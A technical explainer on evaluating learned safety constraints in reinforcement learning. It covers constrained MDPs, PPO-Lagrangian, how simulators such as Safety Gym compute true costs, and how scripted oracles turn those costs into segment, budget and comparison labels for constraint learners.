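# Evaluating learned safety constraints with labels from simulator oracles

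## What a learned safety constraint is and why a simulator grades it

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, a reward function scores the outcome, and the training algorithm shifts the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) towards behaviour that scores higher. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, a cost, that marks harmful steps, and limits how much cost the agent may accumulate. Usually the designer writes the cost function by hand. In a smaller line of work, the agent instead infers the cost function from examples or from a person's judgements, and the inferred function is a learned safety constraint. To test whether the inference works, researchers mostly use a simulator that already contains a hand-written cost function. They hide that function from the learner, replace the human judge with a script that reads it, and then use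 it again to grade the result.

### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard picture comes from OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated robot tasks, and from the paper behind it. There Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) as the common formalism for the field. Their simplest robot moves on a flat floor, with one actuator for turning and one for driving, and earns reward for reaching a goal. Circular hazards lie on the floor. They are not physical, so nothing stops the robot from driving straight through one, but each step it spends inside costs 1, and every other step costs 0. With $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$, $c_t$ for the cost, $\tau$ for the trajectory (the states and actions of one episode) and $\pi$ for the policy, the problem is

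$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big] \le d .$$

The number $d$ is the budget. Many papers also multiply each term by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ a little below 1, so later steps count less. Ray and colleagues ran episodes of 1,000 steps with $d = 25$, which lets the robot spend 2.5% of its time in hazards.

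That is an average over episodes, so it can hide high costs in some of them. A policy that incurs no cost in half its episodes and a cost of 50 in the other half has an expected cost of 25 and satisfies the constraint. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call this kind of constraint soft. Setting $d$ to the smallest possible cost, normally zero, gives a hard constraint, which rules out all violations.

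Ray and colleagues argue against subtracting a penalty from the reward because no designer can look up which penalty weight produces which level of safety. If the weight is too small, the agent learns to drive through hazards; if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. A budget, by contrast, has a meaning that the designer can state before training. In their benchmark, averaged over 18 environments, their main constrained algorithm kept about 24% of the return of its unconstrained counterpart and about 3% of its excess cost. An agent that ignores the constraint earns far more reward, so these tasks are useful for testing whether an agent has learned the constraint.

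### When nobody can write the cost function

Driving, a recurring example in this literature, is harder to capture in a cost function than entering a circle. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) give two reasons why the cost may be unknown. The function is hard to design because it would have to cover aggressive lane changes, risky overtakes and everything else that counts as bad driving, and people disagree about what counts. Even a good function is hard to evaluate because it has to track every neighbouring car and pedestrian, which takes a lot of computation in a detailed simulator. In *TraCeS*, Low, Gong and Kumar (2025) add that whether a behaviour is safe can depend on context. Time spent outside the lane is easy to measure, but leaving the lane slowly to avoid a pothole is fine, while the same deviation at high speed on a clear road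 is not, so neither a fixed cost for off-lane time nor a fixed tolerance for it is adequate.

An older objection is that designers who get reward functions wrong will presumably get cost functions wrong too, so constraints only move the problem. Ray and colleagues replied that techniques for learning rewards from human data can also learn costs. They conjectured that a learned prohibition would transfer better than a learned goal, because "do not physically strike a human" holds whatever the robot is building. Chirra and colleagues later ran a narrower test, keeping the task the same but changing the robot's body. They learned a cost function while training a simple robot that only turns and drives, leaving out that robot's own motion readings, then used it to train a four-legged robot with no new feedback. On the goal-reaching task, the four-legged robot ended with a cost of 37.3, within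 the budget of 40, compared with 40.9 when it trained on the true cost. Its return was somewhat lower. This is mild evidence because the test used only three random seeds, and it concerns transfer between bodies, not between tasks.

Feedback is one of the two main sources of data for a learned constraint. The agent produces trajectories and an evaluator judges them. In Chirra and colleagues' method, the agent runs its current policy, and the evaluator reviews segments of selected trajectories, marking a segment unsafe if any step in it was unsafe. A classifier learns from those marks which states and actions to treat as unsafe. The policy is then trained with the classifier as its constraint, and the loop repeats. Low and colleagues ask the evaluator only whether a trajectory, or the part of it so far, has stayed acceptable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*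 (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) also asks which of two trajectories is safer.

The other source is demonstrations by an expert who respects the constraint. Learning from them is called inverse constrained reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues illustrate it with a grid. The learner knows the reward, which favours the shortest path to a goal, and plans a straight line, but the expert took a detour. The learner infers that the part of its path the expert never visits must be off limits, plans again, and repeats the process until the two paths agree. This inference depends heavily on knowing the reward, because a detour is informative only if the expert would otherwise have wanted the short way. Many combinations of reward and constraint explain the same demonstrations, so these algorithms typically assume the reward and infer only the constraint. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations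 in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) still sets the problem up this way, fitting a cost function that is low on the expert's trajectories and high on those of other policies.

Demonstrations may not be available, for instance when a robot arm is built so differently from a human arm that nobody can show it what to do. Feedback doesn't require an evaluator who can perform the task, but the evaluator can only reject unsafe behaviour after the agent has produced it, which does no harm in a simulator.

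### Budget and physical limit

Papers in this area use "threshold" for two different quantities, sometimes within one paper. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a simulated runner called HalfCheetah incurs a cost of 1 on every step where its velocity exceeds a predefined threshold, which is a speed. The results table then lists HalfCheetah with a threshold of 5, which is a limit on total cost per episode. Ignoring discounting, the runner may break the speed limit on up to five steps per episode, on average.

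The speed is a physical limit and the 5 is a budget. A physical limit is part of the cost function and determines which steps count as violations. For the robot among hazards, it is the edge of the circle. The budget is separate from the cost function and determines how many violations are allowed. Raising the speed limit reduces the number of steps that count as violations, while raising the budget only allows more violations. The cost function and the budget together make up the true constraint.

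The simulator normally supplies the physical limit, but the experimenter chooses the budget. Safety Gym provides a cost at each step but no budget, and Ray and colleagues describe the budget $d$ as a "human-selected hyperparameter". Li and colleagues chose 5 for their running tasks and 20, 35 and 40 for three navigation tasks, arguing that a uniform budget would make the easy tasks trivial or the hard ones infeasible. They set 20 for the goal-reaching task, where Chirra and colleagues had set 40. Readers therefore need to know the budget to interpret a report that a learner "satisfies the constraint" on that task.

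The distinction also determines what the learner has to infer. Chirra and colleagues tell the learner the budget but hide the cost function, including the physical limit. In seven of their eleven benchmark tasks the budget is zero, so any cost violates the constraint. Low and colleagues hide both the budget and the cost function. Li and colleagues do too, but they fix the learned budget at zero and let learned costs be negative. This is partly justified because "safe" and "unsafe" labels don't determine the scale of the cost. If every step's cost and the budget were multiplied by ten, exactly the same trajectories would pass.

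### PPO-Lagrangian

One algorithm turns up on both sides of many of these comparisons. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a common method that improves a policy in deliberately small steps, and PPO-Lagrangian extends it by charging the agent a price $\lambda$ for each unit of cost. With $J_r(\theta)$ and $J_c(\theta)$ for the expected return and expected total cost of a policy with parameters $\theta$, it looks for a solution of

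$$\max_{\theta}\,\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\; J_r(\theta)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\theta)-d\big).$$

In each round the algorithm runs the policy, estimates its cost, adjusts the policy to raise reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, and then updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda+\eta\,(J_c-d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. Suppose $d = 25$ and $\eta = 0.01$. A measured cost of 35 raises $\lambda$ by 0.1, and a measured cost of 15 lowers it by 0.1, though never below zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes $\lambda$ as a "learned price of constraint violation", which is a good way to think of it. The designer sets the budget, and training finds the penalty weight that nobody could have picked beforehand.

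The Lagrange multiplier does not settle smoothly during training. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, pointed out that its update accumulates past violations, like an integral controller. The multiplier keeps rising while the cost is over budget, so it is too high by the time the cost comes down. The cost then falls well below the budget, the multiplier shrinks, and the cost climbs again. To reduce this oscillation, they made the multiplier also respond to the current size of the violation and its rate of change. How much this helps is in dispute. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that it frequently fails to beat the plain update, and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a different controller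 for the same problem. A policy trained on the true constraint can still finish above the budget, so an overshoot of a few units does not necessarily mean that a learner has learned the wrong constraint. In one circling task of Low and colleagues, PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost averaged 29.1 against a budget of 25.

The PPO-Lagrangian update needs a cost for each step and a budget, and it works the same way whether these are learned or given. Chirra, Low, Li and their colleagues therefore also train their own policies with PPO-Lagrangian, using the learned cost. Low and colleagues, for example, convert a requirement that 90% of trajectories be acceptable into a budget of $-\log 0.9$, about 0.105, on a learned cost measured in the same logarithmic units. Since the learner and a run on the true constraint then use broadly the same policy optimiser, a gap between their results is at least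 partly due to a difference between the learned and true constraints.

### One cost function, three roles

In this kind of evaluation, researchers first use the simulator's cost function to make the labels. Chirra and colleagues use "an automated script" that reads the true cost and provides the labels in the evaluator's place. Li and colleagues call their version a "synthetic oracle". Researchers then use the same function to train a reference method, usually PPO-Lagrangian on the true constraint, whose results mark the level a learner should approach. Finally, they grade the learner's finished policy by running it and adding up the true cost.

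In these papers, "oracle" can mean either the labelling script or the reference method, and Li and colleagues use it for both. Here a simulator oracle is always the script that answers labelling queries by reading the true constraint. Privileged information is anything available in the simulator that the learner is not supposed to receive in the problem as stated, so what counts as privileged depends on the problem. For example, the budget is privileged information in the setting of Low and colleagues but an ordinary input in that of Chirra and colleagues. Low and colleagues sort the methods they compare into those given both the cost and the budget, those given only the budget, and those given neither.

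Labelling trajectories with a script saves human time. Li and colleagues allow each method 20,000 queries. At ten seconds per answer, one run of one method on one task would take a person about 55 hours. When Low and colleagues did use a human labeller, in a small study of whether a simulated runner falls within 150 steps, they used 100 labelled trajectories per seed. A script also gives the same trajectory the same label every time, so another laboratory can repeat the experiment. Finally, the true costs are known, so Low and colleagues can plot their model's predictions against the true total cost of each trajectory, and Li and colleagues can measure the distance between the learned and true cost distributions. Neither check would be possible with a human judge, because a human has no explicit cost function to compare against.

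Constraint learning is meant for cases where nobody can write the cost function, so it is slightly odd to test it on cases where somebody already has, often in a line or two of code. Success in the test is evidence that a method can recover a simple, consistent rule from answers about it. That seems a reasonable first requirement, but it falls short of showing that the method can judge whether an overtake is safe.

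The more immediate difficulty is that the hidden true cost can easily reach the learner. Safety Gym returns it from the same function call that returns the robot's next observation, so the experimenter's code has to withhold it. The true cost can also influence the learner indirectly. Li and colleagues, for example, draw the trajectories for 18,000 of their 20,000 queries from a PPO-Lagrangian agent, which they use elsewhere in the paper as the reference method with access to the true cost. A good final score therefore doesn't show whether the learner succeeded using only the information it was supposed to have.

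## How simulators compute the true cost

After each action, the simulator moves its objects, and a short function reads a few exact quantities from the new state, such as the robot's position, its speed and the objects it touches. The function compares these with physical limits and returns a cost. Papers usually describe this function in a sentence or a formula, but several of those descriptions fit more than one cost function, so readers can tell only from the code which one a learner had to learn.

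### Contact and distance costs

Safety Gym defines its default limits in *engine.py*. Each constraint is off until a task enables it, and tasks can also override the default sizes, which are in metres.

| Object | A step costs 1 when | Default limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, a flat circle | the robot is inside it | radius 0.3 |
| Vase, a light movable box | the robot touches it, or it is moving | vase speed 0.0001 m/s |
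| Pillar, a fixed cylinder | the robot touches it | contact |
| Gremlin, a box that travels in a circle | the robot touches it or comes too close | distance 0.2 |
| Button | the robot presses the wrong one | contact |

For a hazard, the simulator compares the robot's distance from the hazard's centre with the hazard's radius. If the robot is at (0.5, 0.2) and the centre is at (0.7, 0.1), the distance is $\sqrt{0.2^2+0.1^2}\approx 0.22$. That is less than the radius of 0.3, so the cost for that step is 1. The simulator measures the distance from a single point on the robot, so the edge of the robot's body can overlap the circle without adding to the cost.

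Chirra and colleagues use Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to this suite, which documents the same cost differently. According to its *Geom* page, the cost of a step inside a hazard is a coefficient times the difference between the hazard's radius and the agent's distance from its center, which would be about 0.08 in the example. By default, Safety Gym converts every cost to 0 or 1. The *Geom* page does not mention such a setting, so a reader has to check the code to see whether Safety-Gymnasium has one. With a coefficient of 1 and a radius of 0.3, a budget of 25 allows 25 steps inside hazards under the 0/1 rule and at least 83 under the graded rule, where each step costs at most 0.3.

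Both rules add cost for every step in violation, so they measure how long violations last, not how many there are. A robot that drives through the middle of a hazard at 0.02 metres per step spends about 30 steps inside and exceeds a budget of 25. At 0.03 metres per step, it takes the same path in 20 steps and stays within the budget. Li and colleagues also point out that a robot that has just hit an obstacle is likely to commit another violation soon, so a few episodes have total costs far above the rest.

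The objects that carry a cost can differ between levels of the same task. On Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page, level 1 has eight hazards that carry a cost and one vase that does not. Level 2 has ten hazards and ten vases, all of which carry a cost. The robot has a sensor for vases at both levels, so at level 1 a learner has to learn from the labels that hitting the vase is allowed. A person watching the robot would probably label the same collision unsafe. Chirra and colleagues describe their Goal task as having static and dynamic obstacles with a cost of 1 per collision, which could fit more than one level.

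### Boundary, position and speed costs

In the Circle task, the robot earns reward for driving around a circle, and two walls that it can drive through cut off the circle's sides. Chirra and colleagues put the walls at $x = \pm 0.7$ and assign a cost of 1 when $|x| \ge 0.7$, so the robot incurs this cost on every step it spends outside. Safety-Gymnasium's documentation describes a cost of 1 when the robot crosses the boundary outward, which could mean that the cost applies only once per crossing. If a robot leaves and stays out for 200 steps, its total cost would be 200 under the first definition but could be only 1 under the second.

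Position costs work the same way on other robots. The Blocked Swimmer, a robot of three jointed segments, earns reward for moving right and incurs a cost wherever its $x$-coordinate exceeds 0.5. In the Biased Pendulum task, a cart balances a pole and earns a reward of 1 per step while $x \le -0.01$. The reward falls to 0.1 as the cart approaches $x = 0$ and stays there beyond it. A cost of 1 applies when $x \le -0.015$. The cart can therefore earn full reward without cost only in a strip 5 millimetres wide, and a learner that misplaces the limit by that much either misses the full reward or incurs the cost.

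Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) built both tasks for *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Each of the four learners they tested on the pendulum violated the limit in at least 39% of its trajectories, perhaps partly because the strip is narrow.

Speed costs compare the robot's velocity with a limit. According to Safety-Gymnasium's package page, speed tasks had no official library, and researchers constructed the costs from "info", the extra readings a simulator returns with each step. Safety-Gymnasium's documentation now lists speed tasks as one of its families, alongside navigation, vision and multi-agent tasks. The Run tasks in *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022) combine two kinds of cost, one for crossing either side of an avenue and one for exceeding a speed limit specific to the agent's body.

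### The Driver simulator

The most elaborate cost function in Chirra and colleagues' experiments belongs to Driver, a small highway simulator that represents each car by its position, heading and speed. The learner's car incurs a cost of 1 when it leaves the road or drives backward (the reward already penalises both), and further costs when it exceeds a speed limit or comes too close to another car. With $d_x$ for the sideways distance and $d_y$ for the distance along the road, "too close" means

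$$\exp\!\big(-b\,(c_1 d_x^2 + c_2 d_y^2) + ba\big) \ge 0.4,$$

where $a = 0.01$, $b = 30$, $c_1 = 10$ and $c_2 = 2$.

Suppose another car is 0.10 ahead and 0.02 to the side, in the simulator's units. The inner sum is $10(0.02)^2 + 2(0.10)^2 = 0.024$. Multiplying by $-30$ gives $-0.72$, adding $ba = 0.3$ gives $-0.42$, and $\exp(-0.42)\approx 0.66$. This is above 0.4, so the step is a violation. If the gap ahead grows to 0.15, the sum is 0.049, the exponent is $-1.17$ and the result is 0.31, which is below 0.4, so the step is safe. The forbidden zone around a car is an ellipse that reaches about 0.14 ahead and behind but only 0.06 to each side. This lets cars pass in neighbouring lanes.

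The paper's formula has no brackets around the exponent, and the calculation above includes $+ba$ in the exponent. If the term is outside, the second example gives $\exp(-1.47)+0.3\approx 0.53$ and becomes a violation, and the forbidden zone is almost 40% longer and wider. Two laboratories rebuilding the task from the printed formula could therefore label the same drive differently.

### Other kinds of cost

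Suites outside robot locomotion compute costs from other quantities. Powerzoojax's *reward cost split* page lists separate costs for voltage violations, overheated lines and reserve shortfalls in a simulated power grid. The simulator can return each cost by name, so an experimenter can hide one from the learner and leave the others visible.

According to MASA's *Cost Function* page, MASA first turns the state into a set of named facts, and the cost function then maps that set to a number. This makes the rule easy to inspect, since two states with the same facts always have the same cost. MASA's constraints can also keep counters or other memory across steps, so whether a trajectory is acceptable may depend on the order of events.

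worv-ai's *cost model*, part of a benchmark for delivery robots, is further from the 0/1 pattern because it measures cost in dollars. A failed delivery leads to compensation, with the food priced at $31.93 and the delivery at $3.49. The cost of hitting a pedestrian depends on the probability of each grade of injury given the change in speed. These are financial costs, not CMDP costs, but they show how much a 0/1 contact cost leaves out. In Safety Gym, for example, one step of contact with a pillar costs 1 whether the robot brushes it or rams it.

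### Where the physical limits come from

Very few of these limits come from a study of harm. Chirra and colleagues set the speed limit for their three running robots at half of $v_{\max}$, the highest velocity that an agent reached after training with PPO for ten million steps on reward alone. The true constraint therefore depends on another agent's training run. If that agent peaks at 6 metres per second, the limit is 3 and a runner moving at 2.8 is safe. The same runner would be unsafe if a different random seed produced a peak of 5, because the limit would then be 2.5. A single unusually fast moment can also raise the maximum. Anyone repeating the experiment needs the resulting speeds as well as the procedure. Chirra and colleagues describe these tasks as part of Safety-Gymnasium, so the speeds are presumably in the code of the release they used.

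A limit is useful for evaluation only if some agent would break it. Liu and colleagues say they set their position limits "experimentally", looking for values that matter. They trained one agent without the constraint and confirmed that it broke the limit to collect more reward. They trained another on the true constraint and confirmed that it stayed within the limit, usually for less reward.

They applied the same test to highway driving, using tasks built from recorded German traffic with a speed limit of 40 metres per second (144 kilometres per hour) and a minimum gap of 20 metres. A car at that speed covers the gap in half a second, which is unsafe by ordinary driving standards. The limits bind on the benchmark's agents, as the test requires, but a learner that recovers them has recovered a choice about how difficult to make the task, not a standard for safe driving.

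### What the script reads and what the learner observes

The cost function reads the simulator's full state, while the learner usually receives only sensor readings. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Objects* page, the agent in navigation tasks perceives objects through simulated lidar, a ring of numbers with one for each direction, each depending on the distance to an object. Each class of object has its own ring, and all readings are local, with no map of the room. The Goal task uses 16 directions and a range of 3 metres. Safety Gym adds readings from sensors on the robot's body, by default an accelerometer, a velocity sensor, a gyroscope and a magnetometer.

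The default lidar gives enough information to determine the cost from hazards. When several hazards lie in one direction, it gives the distance to the closest, which is the only one that can affect the cost. In Safety Gym's default version, the reading for a distance $D$ is $e^{-D}$, so a hazard 0.3 metres away gives a reading of $e^{-0.3}\approx 0.74$. The cost then depends only on whether the largest hazard reading is at least 0.74, and a learner could represent this rule with one number.

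Vases are harder for two reasons. First, each vase is a box that the simulator places at a random angle, and the default lidar measures the distance to its centre. With the default size, the surface is 0.1 metres from the centre at the middle of a face and 0.14 metres at a corner, so at the same lidar reading a robot may touch one vase and clear another that stands at a different angle. Second, a vase that is still sliding keeps incurring cost after the robot has left it, and a single lidar reading contains no velocity. The accelerometer may register the impact, but it can't detect the vase sliding afterwards.

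When two states produce the same observation but different costs, a constraint model that sees only that observation can't reproduce both labels, even with more data or a larger network. Giving the model several consecutive readings can help, because the change between them can show, for example, that a vase is moving. The size of the problem therefore depends partly on which inputs the experimenter gives the model.

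The Circle task has a milder version of this problem. Safety-Gymnasium's page for the task lists one lidar, which detects the circle, and none for the walls. To know that $x$ has passed 0.7, a learner has to combine its distance from the centre, the direction of the centre and its own heading. Each of the lidar's 16 directions covers 22.5 degrees. If the robot is 1 metre from the centre and can place itself only between 34 and 56 degrees from the $x$-axis, its $x$-coordinate is between 0.56 and 0.83, so it could be on either side of the wall. By default, Safety Gym reduces this problem by letting a reading spill into the neighbouring directions, which narrows the range of possible angles. Chirra and colleagues' point robot violated the limit on only 1.9% of steps, so the observation must contain most of what it needed, although a cautious robot could achieve this rate without locating the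 wall exactly.

A single number in the observation can determine whether a position cost is learnable. The usual version of the swimmer gives the agent 8 numbers and leaves out the robot's absolute position. A limit at $x = 0.5$ would then be nearly undetectable, because a swimmer at 0.4 and one at 0.6 can have identical readings. The swimmer in Liu and colleagues' benchmark has 10 numbers, which matches the usual 8 plus the two coordinates. Speed costs can have a small mismatch even when the observation includes velocity. If the script computes speed from the distance covered during a step and the sensor gives the speed at the end of the step, the two values will sometimes fall on opposite sides of the limit.

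An incomplete observation is sometimes harmless. Liu and colleagues note that the features in their highway tasks only partly describe the traffic, but they include the car's own speed and the distances to nearby vehicles, which are the two quantities the limits apply to. In Safety-Gymnasium's button task, the cost depends on a hidden timer. For ten steps after the robot reaches its target, pressing a wrong button adds no cost. The buttons also disappear from the sensors during those steps, so the learner can tell that the rule is suspended. In Driver, the observation is complete because it lists the state of every car.

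### Measuring the ceiling

The best possible accuracy on a task has an exact definition. Write $o$ for whatever the constraint model receives, and $\eta(o)$ for the probability that a step with that input is a violation. The best any model can do is to answer "unsafe" when $\eta(o)$ is above one half and "safe" otherwise, which leaves an error of

$$\mathbb{E}_{o}\big[\min(\eta(o),\,1-\eta(o))\big].$$

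If the input always determines the cost, $\eta(o)$ is 0 or 1 everywhere and the lowest possible error is zero. Suppose instead that on 20 of 1,000 steps, the robot is at a distance where it may or may not be touching a vase, and it touches one on 10 of them. Any model will make at least 10 errors on average, so the ceiling on accuracy is 99%. Because violations are rare, a model can reach that ceiling and still miss most of them. If the robot touches a vase on 15 steps in total, a model that labels all 20 doubtful steps safe and every other step correctly misses 10 of the 15 violations.

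An evaluator can estimate this ceiling because the simulator supplies labels automatically. The evaluator first runs a range of policies, including careless ones and ones that stay close to the limit, and records the input to the learner's constraint model and the true cost at every step. The evaluator then trains a classifier on those pairs and tests it on whole trajectories held out from training. Neighbouring steps are nearly identical, so splitting by step would make the result look too good. The evaluator adds labels and enlarges the network until the test error stops falling.

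The remaining error could still come from a weakness in the classifier rather than from missing information. Training a second classifier on the full simulator state, including rotations and velocities, helps to distinguish these causes. If the second classifier is almost perfect and the first levels off at 97%, the missing 3% is mostly due to information absent from the first classifier's inputs. If both level off at 97%, the network or its training is the more likely cause.

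The result holds only for the trajectories in the test, since a policy that keeps well away from vases seldom meets a case where the observation leaves the cost unclear. The reference method, PPO-Lagrangian trained on the true constraint, receives the exact cost of every step, even where the observation doesn't determine it. Part of its lead over a learner may therefore come from the limits of the learner's sensors.

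Chirra and colleagues ran something close to the first half of this test. On the goal-reaching task with the simple robot, their script labelled every step of about 7,900 trajectories of 1,000 steps each. The learned cost followed the true cost closely, which suggests that a learned cost can be very accurate on that task when every step is labelled. On the circling task, where each 500-step trajectory received a single label, the learned cost was somewhat too high. Training a classifier on step-by-step labels would show how much of that excess comes from the coarse labels and how much from the missing wall sensor.

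## How the true cost is turned into labels

The simulator computes a cost for every step, but an evaluator would usually give a coarser judgement, such as a verdict on a stretch of driving. The labelling script therefore reduces the costs to the kind of label the method uses. The methods of Chirra, Low, Li and their colleagues use four kinds of label between them, and the kind used determines what a learner can infer about the cost and the budget.

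### Four rules applied to the same trajectories

Take four invented trajectories of ten steps each, with a budget of 3. The table divides each trajectory into two segments of five steps.

| Trajectory | Cost of each step | Total | First segment | Second segment | Any violation in the episode? | Over budget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 00000 00000 | 0 | safe | safe | no | no |
| B | 00010 00000 | 1 | unsafe | safe | yes | no |
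| C | 01100 01000 | 3 | unsafe | unsafe | yes | no |
| D | 00000 11111 | 5 | safe | unsafe | yes | yes |

A step label is the cost of one step, so the script copies the second column. An any-violation label marks a segment unsafe if at least one step in it is a violation. Chirra and colleagues use this rule and allow a segment to be anything from one step to the whole episode. An over-budget label marks a trajectory unsafe if its total cost exceeds the budget. Low and colleagues and Li and colleagues both use this rule. A comparison records which of two trajectories has the lower total cost. Here, A ranks above B, B above C and C above D.

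The rules label C and D differently. The any-violation rule marks both halves of C unsafe, but C is within budget. It marks the first half of D safe, although D as a whole is over budget. Any-violation labels also depend on where the segments begin. If D's five violations started one step earlier, both of its segments would be unsafe, although its total would still be 5.

Chirra and colleagues considered judging a segment by the number of unsafe states in it, or leaving the judgement to the evaluator. They rejected both because people would answer less consistently. This seems right for people, since someone watching a robot can notice a collision more reliably than the difference between 25 and 26 steps inside a hazard. A script can count the steps exactly, so an evaluation with scripted labels can't show which rule suits people better.

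Low and colleagues apply the over-budget rule at checkpoints during an episode as well as at the end. With checkpoints after steps 5 and 10, D is acceptable at the first and in violation at the second. The two labels show that the total passed the budget between steps 6 and 10. Costs are never negative, so once a trajectory goes over budget, every later checkpoint is also labelled in violation. Low and colleagues' script gives a label every 20 steps in the running and circling tasks and every 5 steps in the shorter Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks.

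Li and colleagues combine two kinds of label. Each item in their data is a pair of trajectories with a comparison and an over-budget label for each. They fit the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of pairwise choice. If $\hat C(\tau)$ is the learned total cost of a trajectory, the predicted probability that $\tau_1$ is preferred to $\tau_2$ is

$$\sigma\big(\hat C(\tau_2)-\hat C(\tau_1)\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} .$$

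They treat the over-budget label as one more comparison, with an imaginary trajectory whose true cost is exactly the budget. They fix that trajectory's learned cost at zero, so the probability that $\tau$ is safe is $\sigma(-\hat C(\tau))$. If the learned cost is −1 for C and 2 for D, the model gives a probability of about 0.95 that C is preferred to D, 0.73 that C is safe and 0.12 that D is safe.

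A label can depend on details such as whether a cost equal to the budget is acceptable. Low and colleagues define an acceptable trajectory as one whose cost is at most the budget, but their description of the experiments requires the cost to be below it. With a budget of 25, a trajectory that costs exactly 25 is acceptable only under the first rule. With a budget of zero, the second rule would reject every trajectory, including one with no violations.

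Comparisons have a similar gap when two trajectories have the same cost, which happens often with whole-number costs, so the script needs a rule for ties. Discounting can also change the labels. Li and colleagues give a discounted formula for total cost. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common choice, thirty violations in the last hundred steps of a 1,000-step episode would add up to less than 0.004, which is within any of their budgets. A script that sums undiscounted costs would label the same trajectory over budget for a limit of 20.

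### Which labels depend on the budget

If the budget in the example drops from 3 to 1, trajectory C exceeds it, and its over-budget label changes from safe to unsafe. The step labels, any-violation labels and comparisons all stay the same, because the script doesn't use the budget to produce them. A learner therefore cannot infer from any-violation labels, even millions of them, how many violations the designer will tolerate. Chirra and colleagues have to give their learner the budget separately.

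Over-budget labels contain information about the budget. Someone who knew the four totals and saw that C passed and D failed could conclude that the budget is at least 3 and less than 5. The label on a trajectory with a total of 4 would show which whole number it is. The learner doesn't know the totals, so it can't recover the budget as a number in the simulator's units, but it can learn the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable trajectories. In the problems that Low, Li and their colleagues set, the labels are the legitimate way for the learner to get that information.

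Comparisons alone don't determine the line between safe and unsafe, because A, B, C and D rank the same whether the budget is 0, 3 or 100. Li and colleagues therefore also need the over-budget labels.

A budget learned from labels is harder to change later. If the designer tightens it from 25 to 10, some of the old labels marking whether a trajectory is over budget become wrong, and the script has to relabel those trajectories. A cost function learned from step labels can stay the same, and the designer only changes the budget given to the policy optimiser.

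When the budget is zero, the over-budget and any-violation rules give a whole episode the same label, because costs are never negative and the total is above zero exactly when at least one step has a positive cost. Much of the published evidence comes from this case. In all seven of Chirra and colleagues' zero-budget benchmark tasks, the segment is the whole episode, so their any-violation labels are also over-budget labels. In the four tasks with a positive budget, they use step labels. Their main benchmark results therefore never combine whole-episode any-violation labels with a positive budget, where the two rules can give different labels.

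### How a segment's label becomes a cost for each step

PPO-Lagrangian needs a cost for each step, but a segment label doesn't show which step was at fault. Working this out is called credit assignment. Chirra and colleagues start from the any-violation rule. If $p(s_t,a_t)$ is the learner's estimate that the state and action at step $t$ are safe, the whole segment is safe with probability

$$p(\text{segment}) = \prod_{t} p(s_t,a_t).$$

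The natural method is to choose $p$ to make the observed labels as likely as possible. This fails for long segments because the product is too small. Even if the model gives each step a 99% probability of being safe, it gives a 1,000-step segment a probability of only 0.00004. An "unsafe" label then hardly changes the model, which already gives that label a probability close to 1. When Chirra and colleagues tried this method with whole-episode labels, the gradients quickly vanished or exploded.

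They solve this by giving every step the label of its segment and training an ordinary classifier on the steps. In the example above, four of the eight segments are unsafe, so twenty steps are labeled "unsafe", though only nine are violations. With whole-episode labels, thirty steps are labeled "unsafe", and twenty-one of them are safe. The script labels every segment and episode correctly, and the errors come only from applying those labels to individual steps.

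The classifier can still sort this out to some extent, because a safe state also turns up in safe segments. Suppose a state and action occur $d_g$ times in safe segments and $d_b$ times in unsafe ones. The classifier's loss for that pair is

$$-\,d_g\log p \;-\; d_b\log(1-p),$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$p = \frac{d_g}{d_g+d_b}.$$

The estimate is the share of occurrences that fall in safe segments. The learned cost is 1 if $p$ is below one half and 0 otherwise. A real violation can never occur in a safe segment, so it has $d_g = 0$ and always receives a cost of 1, while a safe step may receive either 0 or 1.

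Suppose the state of a robot driving across open floor, far from any hazard, appears in ten segments. In six of them the robot hits something at another moment, so those segments are unsafe. The estimate is $4/(4+6) = 0.4$, which is below one half, so the learned cost function marks the state as a violation. If one of the six had been safe, the estimate would have been exactly 0.5 and the cost 0.

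### Overestimated costs

Chirra and colleagues prove that this error can only make the learned cost too high. For a fixed policy, the learned cost exceeds the true cost by the expected number of visits (discounted if the cost is discounted) to safe states that occur more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. A policy that satisfies the learned constraint must therefore satisfy the true one. The proof assumes that every state and action appears in the labelled data and that the classifier reaches the best estimate for each of them separately. A neural network generalises between similar states and can err in either direction, so in practice the learned cost tends to be too high but is not guaranteed to be.

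They expect the error to shrink with more data or shorter segments. Shorter segments do help, and with one step per segment the error disappears. More data helps only if it comes from a safer policy. Under the same policy, a state that occurs in unsafe segments 60% of the time will have an estimate near 0.4 after ten segments or ten thousand. If the robot crosses the same floor in ten more segments and only one is unsafe, the counts become 13 safe and 7 unsafe, the estimate rises to 0.65, and the cost correctly drops to 0.

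For a rough estimate of how long segments can be, suppose 4% of steps are violations, scattered independently. The probability that a safe step's segment of $k$ steps contains a violation is then $1-0.96^{\,k-1}$. This passes one half at $k = 18$, so with segments of 18 steps or more the method would judge every safe step unsafe. Real violations come in runs, which allows somewhat longer segments, but whole episodes of 1,000 steps are still too long in a task where nearly every episode includes a violation.

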